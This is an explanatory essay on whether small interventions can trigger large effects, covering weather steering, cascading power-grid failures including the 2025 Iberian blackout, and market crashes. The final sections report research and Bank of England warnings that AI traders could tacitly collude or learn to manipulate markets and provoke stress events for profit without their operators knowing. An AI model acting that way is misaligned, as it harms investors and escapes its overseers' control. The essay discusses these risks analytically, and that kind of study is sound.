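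The interventions from the new method look more plausible. They mostly affect the lower and middle atmosphere, and some of the rain moves to neighbouring areas. Ueyama and colleagues also fed them into GraphCast. In the three cases they show, rainfall decreased clearly in India and Brazil but only partly in Japan, where a typhoon caused the rain. They have not tested the interventions in a physics-based model, and they warn that the changes might die out in one, because temperature and wind have to be in balance for a disturbance to persist. GraphCast is a weak substitute for that test, since it was trained on the same kind of coarse records as GenCast and may share its errors.

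If the intervention did move the rain, the people it fell on would react, even though the storm would not. They would have reason to object, and they might blame the operators even for floods that would have happened anyway.

All the computer-designed interventions described here exist only in simulations. They are also large compared with the phone call. Even in the test on a single small cloud, the program changed the wind throughout a cell 500 metres wide, and in the simulation of Japan and Korea it had to change the wind over about 10,000 km². The successful interventions act within hours of the intended effect or make corrections every hour. None comes from a search for a butterfly-sized act whose effect arrives weeks later, and Lorenz's limit is a good reason to think such a search would fail.

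Changing a forecast could take a much smaller intervention than changing the weather. Ueyama and colleagues cite work by Erik Imgrund and others, who found that false data equivalent to tampering with a single weather satellite can mislead AI forecasting models. Someone who wanted a city to evacuate might find it easier to fake a hurricane forecast than to steer a hurricane. The deception would have to remain believable when compared with other models and with reports from ships, aircraft and radar, and it would last only until the real weather arrived.

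## Power grids and the search for failures that spread

A failure in a power grid can spread across a country in seconds, through equipment that engineers built and can simulate. The effect of one gust of wind, by contrast, is lost among those of countless others within weeks. Grid operators have to guard against the small sets of failures that would do the most damage, so researchers have searched for them. Grids are therefore one of the few systems in which people have deliberately looked for small interventions with large effects and published how well the search worked.

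### How a cascade runs

Electricity flows along every route between power stations and customers at once, and the electrical properties of the lines determine how much each one carries. When a line fails, its share moves to the other routes almost immediately.

Suppose three identical lines supply a town that uses 300 megawatts (MW). Each carries 100 MW and can safely carry 140. If a storm brings one line down, the other two have to carry 150 MW each. The overloaded lines heat up and sag, and one fails when it touches a tree or when a protective relay disconnects it. The last line then has to carry all 300 MW, so it disconnects too and the town loses power. This is a cascade, a chain of failures in which each one makes the next more likely.

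Soltan, Mazauric and Zussman (2014), in *Cascading Failures in Power Grids*, describe how a computer simulates the same process in a large grid:

1. Remove the lines that have failed. If this splits the grid, match supply and demand within each part.
2. Calculate the new flow on every remaining line.
3. Remove every line whose flow exceeds its capacity and go back to the first step. Stop when no line is overloaded.

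The second step usually relies on a simplification called the DC approximation. The flow from point i to point j is

flow = (θ_i − θ_j) / x_ij,

where θ is the position of the alternating voltage in its cycle at each point, and x is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current. The flows into and out of every point must also balance. These equations are easy to solve because they are linear, but they ignore differences in the size of the voltage. They are accurate when the differences in θ are small, as they are in normal operation. In *The N - k Problem in Power Grids* (2008), Daniel Bienstock and Abhinav Verma concede that the approximation is questionable for a grid in trouble. They use it anyway, like most people who need many simulations, because the exact equations are so much harder to solve.

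Cascades can jump between distant parts of a grid rather than spreading from each line to its neighbours, as successive failures did in the blackout in India in July 2012. Soltan and colleagues prove that in the DC model the distance between one failure and the next can be arbitrarily large.

They also prove that a failure can be disastrous on its own but do little harm when combined with other failures. Suppose that 60 of the town's 300 MW go to a factory at the end of a separate line. If one of the three main lines fails, everyone loses power. If the factory's line fails at the same moment, the two remaining main lines carry only 120 MW each, and only the factory loses power. Operators use this effect when they cut off some customers to keep the power on for the rest. It complicates the search for dangerous failures, because adding a failure doesn't always make things worse.

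To prevent cascades, operators follow the N-1 rule, which requires a grid with N components to keep working after the loss of any one of them. The town would satisfy it by using no more than 280 MW, which two lines can carry. In a real grid, operators simulate the loss of each component in turn and change the output of power stations if any loss would cause an overload. For 10,000 lines this takes 10,000 simulations, which are easy to run.

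### Searching for combinations

The rule doesn't cover every combination of failures. The N-k problem is to find which k of a grid's N components would do the most damage if they failed together. A grid of 10,000 lines has about 5 × 10^7 pairs, 1.7 × 10^11 triples and 4 × 10^14 sets of four. A computer that could simulate each combination in a thousandth of a second would finish the pairs in 14 hours, the triples in five years and the sets of four in about 13,000 years. A million such computers would need five days for the sets of four, and by then demand and generation would have changed many times.

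Bienstock and Verma treat the problem as a game with two moves. A fictional attacker first removes some lines. A controller then decides which generators to run, how much each produces and how much of the demand to meet. The attack succeeds if even the controller's best response leaves the share of demand met below a threshold T. The task is to find the smallest set of lines A such that

demand met after losing A, under every possible response < T × total demand.

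The worst possible damage can rise sharply with the number of lines that fail. Bienstock and Verma give the example of a grid in which no two failures can cut supply by more than 5%, but certain combinations of three can halve it. Testing every pair would make such a grid look safer than it is.

Their program proposes an attack, looks for a response that defeats it, and uses that response to rule out many other attacks at once, so it doesn't have to try every set of lines. On a standard test grid with 57 buses (the points where lines, generators and customers connect) and 78 lines, it found every answer in less than five minutes. On a grid with 118 buses and 186 lines, it took just over two hours to prove that no set of four lines could push supply below 80%. There are 48 million such sets, and the controller can choose among 131,072 combinations of generators. A second, more approximate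 method could handle much larger grids.

This game leaves out the cascade. It tests whether some workable arrangement exists after the failures, and assumes the controller finds it before anything else trips. In a real emergency the controller has only minutes or seconds, so the damage could be worse.

Soltan and colleagues did include cascades, and proved that finding the most damaging set of lines of a given size is NP-hard. By some measures of damage, even finding an approximate answer is hard. In *Finding K Contingency List in Power Networks* (2017), Banerjee, Pal and colleagues used a simpler model of how components depend on one another, and showed that choosing the K components whose loss would bring down the most others is NP-complete. But they wrote a fast program that usually came close to the best answer on test grids.

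These proofs concern searches in which k, the number of failures, can grow with the grid. If k stays at two or three, the number of combinations grows only as a fixed power of N, so the search is in P, though it may still be slow.

For pairs, it need not even be slow. Turitsyn and Kaplunovich (2012), in *Fast Algorithm for N-2 Contingency Problem*, start from the results of the ordinary N-1 check, which show how much of each line's power would move to every other line if it failed. Let L_zx be the fraction of line x's flow f_x that moves to line z. If x and y fail together, the flow on z changes by

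A_xy L_zx f_x + A_yx L_zy f_y.

The factors A correct for the power that the two failed lines would have shifted onto each other. For most pairs that power is almost zero, so both factors are close to 1 and the effects add up.

The program works out the largest value that each term could have on any line in the grid. If the two maximums together could not overload any line, the program discards the pair as safe without simulating it. It then repeats the calculation with tighter limits for the remaining pairs. On a model of the Polish grid with 3,269 lines, this cut 5.3 million pairs to 17,928 in one round and to 6,128 in the next. An exhaustive check found that 524 pairs, about one in 10,000, would overload another line, and all of them were among the 6,128. The method never discards a dangerous pair as long as the DC approximation holds, and it takes roughly as much computation as checking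 single failures.

The pruning method works well because dangerous pairs are rare. On a grid under heavy strain, more pairs would remain after pruning and need a full simulation. The method also finds only the first overload, which may or may not start a cascade. The modelled grid did not quite satisfy the N-1 rule, because the loss of any one of 27 lines would cause an overload on its own. Turitsyn and Kaplunovich had to set those lines aside.

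A program from 2012 can find the dangerous pairs of failures in a grid, so computational hardness gives little protection against small combinations. A more capable AI might help more with sets of five or ten, where there are too many combinations to check them all and the search depends on guessing well. In either case, the grid's operator can run the same search with better data and respond to a dangerous combination by changing the power flows.

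### Weak regions and uncertain outcomes

In *Small vulnerable sets determine large network cascades in power grids*, Yang, Nishikawa and Motter (2017) studied which lines tend to fail during cascades, whatever starts them. Their model covered the grid of the United States and southern Canada, with more than 100,000 transmission lines. They used 46 snapshots of the grid from 2008 to 2013, covering different seasons and both high and low demand.

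In each simulated event, Yang and colleagues removed three lines at random and tracked what happened. Lines warmed up as their flow increased, and failed when they overheated. The researchers called these primary failures. In secondary failures, a line goes dead only because the failure of other lines has cut it off. Secondary failures were almost four times as common as primary ones.

Parallel lines between two places count as one link here, so that snapshots can be compared. Only 10.8% of links ever had a primary failure. A fifth of those, or 2.16% of all links, accounted for about 85% of the primary failures. On average, far fewer than 1% of lines were vulnerable in a given snapshot. The vulnerable sets in different snapshots overlapped more than they would by chance, but few lines were vulnerable in every snapshot.

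Somebody with this model could therefore find the weak parts of the grid without predicting any particular cascade. The averages are a good guide to where a grid needs strengthening, and Yang and colleagues suggest giving priority to lines with a record of primary failures. Strengthening a line, like moving a disk on the pinball table, has a lasting effect that needs no further attention. But Yang and colleagues warn that it could shift the weakness to lines that were previously safe.

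The result of a given disturbance is much less certain. Average cascade size differed between snapshots by a factor of ten to a hundred, and the same initial failures could do no damage under some conditions and cause a large cascade under others. Large cascades were more likely when the first failures happened near vulnerable lines, but which lines were vulnerable also changed.

The outcome depends mostly on how much power each line is carrying at that moment, which an operator can measure, so this uncertainty differs from the kind that limits weather forecasts. An outsider planning weeks ahead would have to forecast demand, weather, repairs under way and the operators' decisions. Even Yang and colleagues needed a non-disclosure agreement to get their data.

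When checked against records of real outages, the model produced about the right mix of small and large cascades. This supports using it for averages, but doesn't show that it could have predicted how any one of those outages would develop.

Some researchers have tried to judge a grid's weaknesses from a map of its connections, without electrical data. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, tested this approach on 40 areas of the eastern US grid with a total of 29,261 buses. They simulated random and targeted failures and measured how far apart the surviving points were, how many generators each could still reach, and how much demand went unmet in a simulated cascade. The first two measures used only the map.

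Averaged over many simulations, all three measures showed more damage from targeted failures than from random ones, but they agreed poorly on individual simulations. The number of generators that customers could still reach had a correlation of 0.477 with blackout size, so it accounted for less than a quarter of the variation. Many disturbances that barely affected the map caused very large blackouts. The most dangerous kind of target also differed between the three measures.

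One such mistake looked like the discovery of a hidden leverage point. A 2009 study used a simplified model, in which a failed point passes its load to its immediate neighbours, and concluded that failures at points carrying little power could do disproportionate damage. The claim attracted attention from government and the press. When Hines and colleagues simulated the physics, the failure of ten lightly used points cut supply by 5% on average, compared with 20% for ten random points. They measured use somewhat differently, but the surprising effect seems to have come from the simplified model.

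### The blackout in Spain and Portugal

At 12:33 pm on 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and took 16 hours to restore its grid, while Portugal lost 5,900 MW and took 12 hours. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Its web page *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the event as the most severe in Europe for over 20 years and the first of its kind.

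The cascade involved rising voltage and did not start with overloaded lines. Voltage depends on reactive power, which moves back and forth between parts of the grid during each cycle without doing useful work. Equipment that supplies reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. A heavily loaded line absorbs reactive power, while a lightly loaded one supplies it, so the voltage tends to rise when the flow on long lines falls.

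ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) found no single cause. The voltage had been unusually variable since 10:30. Around noon, power began to swing back and forth across the grid. The Spanish and French operators damped these oscillations with an agreed procedure, but it also reduced the flow on the lines, which raised the voltage, though not beyond the permitted range. The voltage was at times low during the oscillations, so operators had disconnected some of the coils that absorb reactive power. Staff had to reconnect them by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the coils' capacity was in use.

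Other equipment that could have held the voltage down did too little. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Some conventional power stations absorbed less than the rules required. Spain also allowed its main grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, leaving little room below the voltage at which generators disconnect to protect themselves. Many generators had protection settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs.

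The final sequence took 24 seconds.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators producing 355 MW disconnect |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnects |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

Each generator that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. The lost generation then lowered the frequency, and automatic systems cut off customers to restore the balance between supply and demand. ENTSO-E reports that this defence could not stop a blackout caused by high voltage. Cutting off customers corrects a shortage of generation, but it also disconnects equipment that absorbs reactive power, which pushes the voltage up.

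The first loss, 355 MW, was about 1.4% of Spain's demand and less than the output of one large power station. This small event had an enormous effect because of two hours of unusual conditions and weaknesses that had built up over years. Someone who had singled out the same generators a month earlier would have had no reason to expect that losing them would cause a blackout. The procedure against oscillations also recalls Forrester's warning that people find a leverage point and push it the wrong way, although here the operators' actions helped with one problem and made another worse.

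### Whether the models would have shown it

The standard models of cascades could not have produced this blackout. Bienstock and Verma, Soltan and colleagues, Turitsyn and Kaplunovich, Yang and colleagues, and Hines and colleagues all use the DC approximation, which leaves out reactive power and changes in voltage magnitude. Lines in their simulations fail because they carry too much power, whereas the voltage in Spain rose partly because lines were carrying too little. Even a computer fast enough to test every combination of two, three or four lines in such a model would therefore have missed this blackout.

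Engineers have more detailed models that include voltage, and these might have shown the danger, but only if somebody had entered the right conditions and the settings at which real generators disconnect. Entering the settings required by the official rules would have given the wrong answer, because many generators did not follow them. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the expert panel struggled to get good data from several Spanish distribution and generating companies. Some of it was still missing when the panel wrote its first report in October 2025. An outsider would have had little chance of establishing the state of the grid in advance, since investigators with a legal mandate could not do so months afterwards.

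A very capable AI could still have noticed the general danger. The physics was well known, and broad knowledge and patience help in listing the ways rising voltage might disconnect generators. ENTSO-E also considers the remedies already technically feasible. Predicting that a particular loss at 12:32 on a particular Monday would black out two countries is much harder, and would have required the missing settings.

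After the blackout, ENTSO-E recommended changes to voltage control, to the settings at which generators disconnect, and to the automatic defences, so that they can handle rapid changes in voltage. If the companies carry out these recommendations, the same sequence will be less likely to cause another blackout.

### AI on test grids

Researchers are now training AI to predict cascades faster than a simulator can, and to interrupt them. *Physics-Informed Graph Neural Jump ODEs for Cascading Failure Prediction in Power Grids* (Sevak, Jadhav and Bui, 2026) trains a neural network on simulated cascades in grids of 24 and 118 buses, with 20,000 scenarios for each. The network makes a prediction in about 5 milliseconds, 100 to 400 times faster than the simulator.

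The network ranked lines by their risk of failing, and a perfect ranking would score 1. On the larger grid, it scored 0.991 when it predicted the final outcome directly, but 0.887 when it predicted failures round by round, basing each prediction on the previous one. Its estimates of lost demand also got worse, explaining 73% of the variation instead of 95%. The simulated cascades on this grid lasted at most two rounds, so the errors accumulated very quickly.

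*Foundation Models Meet Power Grid Topology for Cascade Prediction* (Biswas and Naeini, 2026) combined a language model with a neural network that uses the grid's connections. From the first four steps of a cascade, the system predicted whether the cascade's final size would be small, medium, large or very large. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.94 on a grid of 118 buses and 0.92 on a grid of 300. A random forest, a much simpler and older method, did just as well on the smaller grid.

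The system did worse on a grid it had not been trained on. After training on the 118-bus grid, it classified 72% of cascades correctly on the 300-bus grid, where always guessing "large" would have been right 44% of the time. With 1,000 labelled examples from the new grid, it reached 83%. An operator could generate such examples by simulation, which requires an accurate model of the grid.

These systems predict how a cascade will develop after it has begun, while others try to stop it. In *Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems*, Liu and Tian (2026) trained a neural network to compare possible responses, such as reconnecting a line or changing the output of generators. It predicts the next five steps for each response, carries out the one predicted to be safest, and then repeats the process using the observed result.

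The test grid had 14 substations and 20 lines. Without intervention, 53.3% of 90 test runs ended in complete failure and 51.1% involved a cascade. With the AI controller, these figures fell to 12.2% and 7.8%. A planner that could try every response in the simulator before acting did only slightly better, at 11.1% and 6.7%. In five of the 90 runs, the initial failure ended the run at once, so no controller could have helped. The AI controller caused no complete failures in the 42 runs that would have survived without it.

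In one run, a line was carrying 180% of its limit. The network predicted that reconnecting a certain line would bring the peak load over the next five steps to 173%, barely better than doing nothing. The actual peak was 87%, which ended the danger. The forecast was wrong by a factor of two, but a roughly correct ranking was enough to steer the grid, because the network had ranked the best response first and the controller could observe the result before its next decision.

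Sami, Biswas and Naeini (2026), in *Adaptive Line Switching for Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems*, used reinforcement learning to train a program by trial and error. The program could respond to each failure by disconnecting another line, which can move power away from an overloaded route. In 100 test cascades on each grid, the best version reduced the number of lost lines by 16% on a 39-bus grid, 21% on a 57-bus grid and 15% on a 118-bus grid. It reduced lost demand by 28% and 25% on the two smaller grids, but by only 5% on the largest.

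Disconnecting lines at random was worse than doing nothing, and on the 39-bus grid it increased the lost demand by about a fifth. So even in a collapsing grid, where small interventions can have large effects, one chosen without a good model is more likely to do harm than good.

All of these test grids are much smaller than real ones. The eastern North American grid studied by Yang and colleagues has about 57,000 buses, nearly 500 times as many as the 118-bus grid. Sevak and colleagues expect that networks for real grids will need a different design, perhaps one that first groups buses into larger blocks. Their simulator also leaves out operators' decisions and hidden faults in protective equipment. Liu and Tian have not tested their controller with measurement errors, communication delays or different protection settings.

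The simulators also have a more basic gap, because none of them appears to include failures caused by high voltage. Biswas and Naeini use the DC approximation, as do Sami and colleagues, and it doesn't calculate voltages. Sevak and colleagues calculate them, but in their simulator a bus fails when its voltage is too low, and they describe no failures from high voltage. An AI trained on these cascades would have had no examples of the high-voltage failures that blacked out Spain and Portugal. Faster computers and better neural networks may allow work on grids of realistic size. But to learn how the equipment in those grids behaves, companies will have to inspect its settings and compare their simulations with the minor disturbances that happen every day.

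## Financial markets, small shocks and AI traders

Financial markets are reactive systems. Thousands of firms look for small events that will move prices, and they change their behaviour when a rival finds one first. A power line, by contrast, behaves the same way whether or not anyone has predicted its failure. Exchanges log every order, so investigators can reconstruct a market collapse almost second by second.

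### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share indices were already down about 4% because investors worried about Greece's debts. Soon after 2:40 pm in New York, they fell another 5–6% in a few minutes, then recovered almost as fast. US shares were worth around $15 trillion at the time, so some $750 billion of value disappeared and returned within about twenty minutes.

The two federal agencies that oversee share and futures trading, the SEC and the CFTC, traced the fall to the E-mini in a joint report that September. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth $4.1 billion, to protect against further losses on its shares. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

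Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long. By 2:41 they owned about 3,300 contracts. They then started to sell, and the price fell 3% in four minutes. With few other buyers left, they passed the same contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The fund's program counted these trades as volume and sold faster. If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, a program that targets 9% of volume will try to sell 4,500 a minute instead of 900, even if no new buyer has arrived.

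At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stopped falling and soon recovered. Individual shares took longer to settle. Investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier, some at a cent and others at $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

People still disagree about the cause. The regulators blamed the large order and the weak state of the market. The E-mini market's operator replied that the order made up less than 9% of trading while it was being carried out. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, which made it look as though more people wanted to sell. He pleaded guilty the next year. The authorities said he had contributed to the crash, but Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin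 thought it highly unlikely that his orders had caused it. Menkveld and Yueshen emphasised a breakdown in arbitrage, the trading that normally keeps prices in different markets in line.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade on that day and the three days before. They found that the 16 busiest high-frequency traders behaved during the crash as they did on other days, buying and selling quickly and holding very little. This usually makes it easier for others to trade, but these firms would not have held $4.1 billion of contracts for someone who wanted to sell quickly.

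Orders of this size did not usually cause crashes. In the previous twelve months, a single trader had sold as many E-minis in one day only twice, and one of those sellers was the same fund company. In that earlier sale, the company used people as well as programs, took account of price, and needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. On 6 May, selling that many took about twenty minutes. Buy orders for E-minis had also shrunk, from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30, less than the value of the planned sale. At their lowest point they were worth $58 million.

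Even on 6 May, the program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by the time the price stopped collapsing and reached its low. It sold the rest by 2:51 p.m., while the price was recovering.

The market for UK government bonds, or gilts, offers a similar comparison. The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* describes heavy selling by hedge funds after war broke out in the Middle East. The funds sold about twice as many gilts as pension funds and insurers had sold in the autumn 2022 crisis before the Bank intervened. The 2022 sales came within one week and overwhelmed the market, while the hedge funds sold over a month and the market kept working.

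Someone watching the E-mini at 2:30 could have seen that buyers were scarce and guessed that a fast sale would push the price down. To predict a fall of 5% and a recovery within minutes, they would have needed to know the rules in many other firms' programs, including when each would stop trading. The fund company did not want the crash and got worse prices as a result of it.

### Two false headlines

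False news is a much cheaper way to move a market. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP) and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 fell by about 1%, or $136 billion, within minutes. It recovered just as quickly once AP and the White House said the story was false.

The second case seems to have been an accident. On 7 April 2025, share prices were falling for a third day after President Trump announced high tariffs. In a television interview that morning, his adviser Kevin Hassett avoided saying whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause. Soon after 10 am, posts on X claimed that Hassett had said Trump was considering one for every country except China. CNBC put the claim on screen, and Reuters repeated it. The S&P 500, which had been down by as much as 4.7%, was briefly up by 3.4%. The White House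 called the story fake news, and most of the gain disappeared within half an hour.

The 2025 tariff rumour moved prices much more than the 2013 report that the president was injured, even though an injury to the president sounds more serious. The market was calm in 2013, but in 2025 investors were waiting for one particular decision that would affect the profits of almost every large company, so a rumour about it was enough to move prices sharply. Investors had judged the decision's importance well. When Trump announced a real 90-day pause two days after the rumour, the S&P 500 rose 9.5% in a day.

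These are some of the clearest small interventions with large effects in any of the systems covered so far. They needed no superintelligence, because anyone could foresee the direction of their effects, such as a pause in the tariffs raising share prices. The hackers did need access to an account that investors trusted. AP had spent more than a century earning that trust, and the same words from an unknown account would probably have done nothing.

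Both effects ended as soon as somebody checked. A false report can still do lasting harm to people who trade in those minutes, and it can set off something that a correction can't undo, such as a bankruptcy. Whether that happens depends on how firms' finances are connected.

### Firms that own one another

Hemenway and Khanna (2016), in *Sensitivity and computational complexity in financial networks*, proved two results about networks of firms that own shares in one another, the first about small changes in ownership.

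Suppose firm B owns assets worth $100 million and 95% of firm A, while A owns 94.9% of B and nothing else. A third firm, C, owns 0.1% of B. Outside investors hold the remaining 5% of A and of B. B's total value includes its stake in A, whose value comes from its stake in B, and so on around the loop. Adding this up gives

100 / (1 − 0.949 × 0.95) = $1,016 million.

C's stake is therefore worth about $1 million, ten times as much as 0.1% of the underlying assets. If that stake moves from C to a fourth firm, D, then C loses everything it had and D gains $1 million. In general, if outsiders hold at least a fraction r of every firm, changes in ownership that add up to ε can change the firms' values by at most

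(ε / r) × total value of the assets.

This limit applies to gains and losses added together, and some networks reach about half of it. When r is small, a tiny change in ownership can have a large effect. Without loops, no firm's value can change by more than ε times the total value of the assets.

The example makes ruin look easier than it is, because D pays nothing for the stake. In an ordinary sale, D would pay C about $1 million and neither would be worse off. The result is more worrying for outsiders valuing the firms, because an analyst who overlooks one small holding could be wrong by ten times as much as expected. An AI would therefore need an almost complete list of who owned what to exploit the network.

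For their second result, Hemenway and Khanna add the assumption that a firm whose value falls below a certain level immediately loses a further amount, for example because lenders lose confidence in it. If the price of every asset is known, a computer can quickly work out which firms fail. But if a regulator knows only that prices might fall by some small total amount, working out how many firms could fail in the worst case is NP-hard, even for a network without loops.

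The proof uses two rows of firms. Each firm in the first row owns one asset and fails if its price falls slightly. Each firm in the second row owns shares in some of the first-row firms and fails if, say, ten of them fail. Every second-row failure brings down eight more firms that depend on it. If prices can fall for only ten assets, the most damaging choice is the ten first-row firms with the most second-row owners in common. If ten second-row firms each own shares in all ten, 100 firms fail. If no three second-row firms all own shares in the same three first-row firms, at most 28 fail. So anyone who could find the worst shock could also find the largest group of this kind, with equal numbers from each row and every possible link between the rows, which was already known to be an NP-hard problem.

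Even a rough estimate is hard to compute, assuming no algorithm solves 3-SAT in about 2^(n^0.75) time. The algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 are much slower than this, so they don't contradict that assumption.

In *Default robustness and worst-case losses in financial networks*, Calafiore, Fracastoro and Proskurnikov (2025) reached a more encouraging conclusion with a standard model of bank debts. In the model, banks owe one another fixed sums and own some of the same assets. When prices fall, a bank that can't pay everyone pays its creditors outside the network first, then divides what is left among the other banks in proportion to what it owes them.

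Calafiore and colleagues calculate two limits on the size of a price shock. Below the first, no bank defaults, whichever prices change. Between the first and the second, some banks may fail to repay other banks in full, but all can still pay their outside creditors. For shocks in this range, they find the worst possible loss by linear programming, a standard technique that solves very large problems quickly.

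| | Hemenway and Khanna | Calafiore and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Links between firms | Shares in one another | Fixed debts |
| Effect of failure | An extra loss, all at once | The firm pays out what it has left |
| What they measure | Number of failures | Total unpaid debt |
| Finding the worst shock | NP-hard | Quick, between the two limits |

The two models give different results mainly because Hemenway and Khanna's network includes an extra loss on failure. In the bank model, a bank that owes $100 million and has only $99 million pays $99 million, so a small shortfall stays small. The mathematics of this model also imply that spreading a fixed total change in prices over several assets never does more damage than concentrating it in the most damaging one, so a program can test the assets one at a time. In Hemenway and Khanna's network, ten slight falls can do far more damage than one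 larger fall, so the program has to search through combinations, as in the N-k problem for power grids.

Real bankruptcies cause extra losses through legal costs, forced sales and panic, so the quick method probably understates the danger. But the hardness proof relies on a network built to be difficult and concerns the worst possible shock, however unlikely, so actual banks may be much easier to analyse.

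Computational hardness also hinders a regulator more than an attacker. The attacker needs only one combination that works and may find it with a good guess, while a regulator who wants to be certain has to show that none exists. But the regulator can instead make every bank hold more capital so that small shocks don't bring any of them down, which is easier because it doesn't require finding the worst shock first.

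### How markets react

Suppose a company's shares reliably rose by 1% every Monday. Traders who noticed would buy on Friday and sell on Monday, raising Friday's price and lowering Monday's. Their trading would remove the pattern, except for any gain too small to cover the cost of trading.

R. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff measured this effect in 2016. They took 97 company characteristics that academics had claimed could predict share returns, and calculated what investors would have earned by trading on them. Returns were 26% lower between the end of the period originally studied and publication than during that period, which suggests that some patterns had been partly luck. After publication, they were 58% lower than in the original period. McLean and Pontiff attributed the further drop mainly to investors who had read the research.

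The patterns did not vanish completely. Some are expensive or risky to trade on, and a few may reward investors for bearing a risk. A more capable AI would probably find new ones sooner than its rivals and could make a lot of money before they caught up. But the more it traded, the more its orders would move the price and reveal what it knew, so it would have to keep finding new patterns, which is a form of steering.

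Regulators and exchanges react too, usually after something has gone wrong, so anyone who tried to repeat one of these episodes would face a different system. In May 2010, trading in all US shares would have stopped only if the Dow Jones index had fallen by 10%, and it fell by slightly less. Within weeks, regulators introduced automatic pauses for individual shares, and they later lowered the threshold for the whole market to 7%. Twitter began to offer a second login check a month after the AP hack. The Bank of England partly attributes the calm gilt market of 2026 to the stronger finances of the pension investments that had failed in 2022.

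These safeguards can create new weaknesses. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and ended it for the day after a 7% fall. As prices approached these limits, investors rushed to sell while they still could, which pushed prices down further. Trading ended early on two of the first four days, the second time after less than half an hour, and the authorities suspended the rule. An AI that understood the rule better than the officials who wrote it might have foreseen this, but so might a thoughtful trader, because the incentive to sell early was obvious.

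### Speculators that plan ahead

Some investors, called positive-feedback investors, buy because a price has risen and sell because it has fallen. A speculator can use their trades to move a price further than the speculator's own trades would alone.

A simple model shows how much further. Suppose a purchase raises a price by $1, and that trend-chasers respond to each rise by buying enough to cause another rise b times as large. The total rise is

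1 + b + b² + … = 1 / (1 − b) dollars.

Suppose a speculator's buying raises a price by $1, and trend-chasers respond to each rise by buying enough to cause a further rise b times as large. If b is 0.5, the price rises by $2 in total, and if b is 0.9, it rises by $10. The speculator can then sell to the trend-chasers before the price falls back. In 1990 Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer and colleagues showed that well-informed speculators who expect trend-chasers to follow can profit by pushing an asset's price above what it is worth. Until then, many economists had thought such speculators would keep prices close to the true value.

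The formula also shows why the effect of a small trade is hardest to predict when it is largest. If the speculator knows b only to within 0.05, an estimate of 0.5 means a rise of between $1.80 and $2.20, while an estimate of 0.9 means a rise of between $6.70 and $20. b also changes when trend-chasers lose money or run out of it.

Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein of the Wharton School show how well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026). Planning matters because the first purchase may look unprofitable by itself. It is profitable only if the speculator accounts for how others will respond to the resulting price.

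Coordination matters because competing speculators tend to spoil the opportunity for one another, as each wants to sell just before the rest. An earlier study by Dou, Goldstein and Ji shows how AI traders can learn to avoid this without communicating. In their simulated market, several speculators know more than others about what an asset is worth. Other investors trade for unrelated reasons, and a market maker sets the price after seeing the total orders. Each speculator is a simple learning program that tries different trades, keeps a score for each one in each situation, and gradually favours those that have earned most.

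The programs learned to trade less aggressively than competitors normally would, which left more profit for all of them. They did so in two ways. When prices contained little random noise, the programs could detect from the price when one of them had traded too heavily. They all then traded aggressively for a while, which made such heavy trading unprofitable. When there was more noise, they could not detect this. Aggressive trades sometimes lost money by chance, and the programs stopped making them too soon. They all ended up trading cautiously because they had the same flaw in how they learned.

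That simulation differs greatly from real trading. It has one asset and fixed rules, and the programs need an enormous number of rounds to learn, during which nothing else about the market changes. A real market would change long before they finished learning. Newer AI models may need fewer rounds, since they can reason about other traders and have been trained on a great deal of writing about past manipulation. But real speculators also face competitors who would notice the profits, and regulators who can see everyone's trades.

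### The Bank of England on AI traders

Jonathan Hall sits on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system. In *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech on AI in finance, Hall (2024) asked whether a tiny change in a price, through bad luck or malice, could flip a trading model from buying to selling.

A year later, the committee warned in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) that more autonomous trading models "might learn that stress events increase their opportunity to make profit" and then act to make such events more likely. The Bank presents this as a future possibility and says that autonomous AI trading did not yet appear to be widespread. It adds that models might learn to manipulate markets without the people in charge intending it or knowing about it.

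The same document discusses herding as a separate danger. If many firms rely on the same few models or the same data, they may buy the same assets and then all try to sell at once, even though none of them wants a crash. The high-frequency traders of 2010 behaved similarly. Each followed its usual rules, but together they made the fall worse. A model that had learned to profit from market stress would instead be searching for a small intervention with a large effect, as the AI in Friedman's story does.

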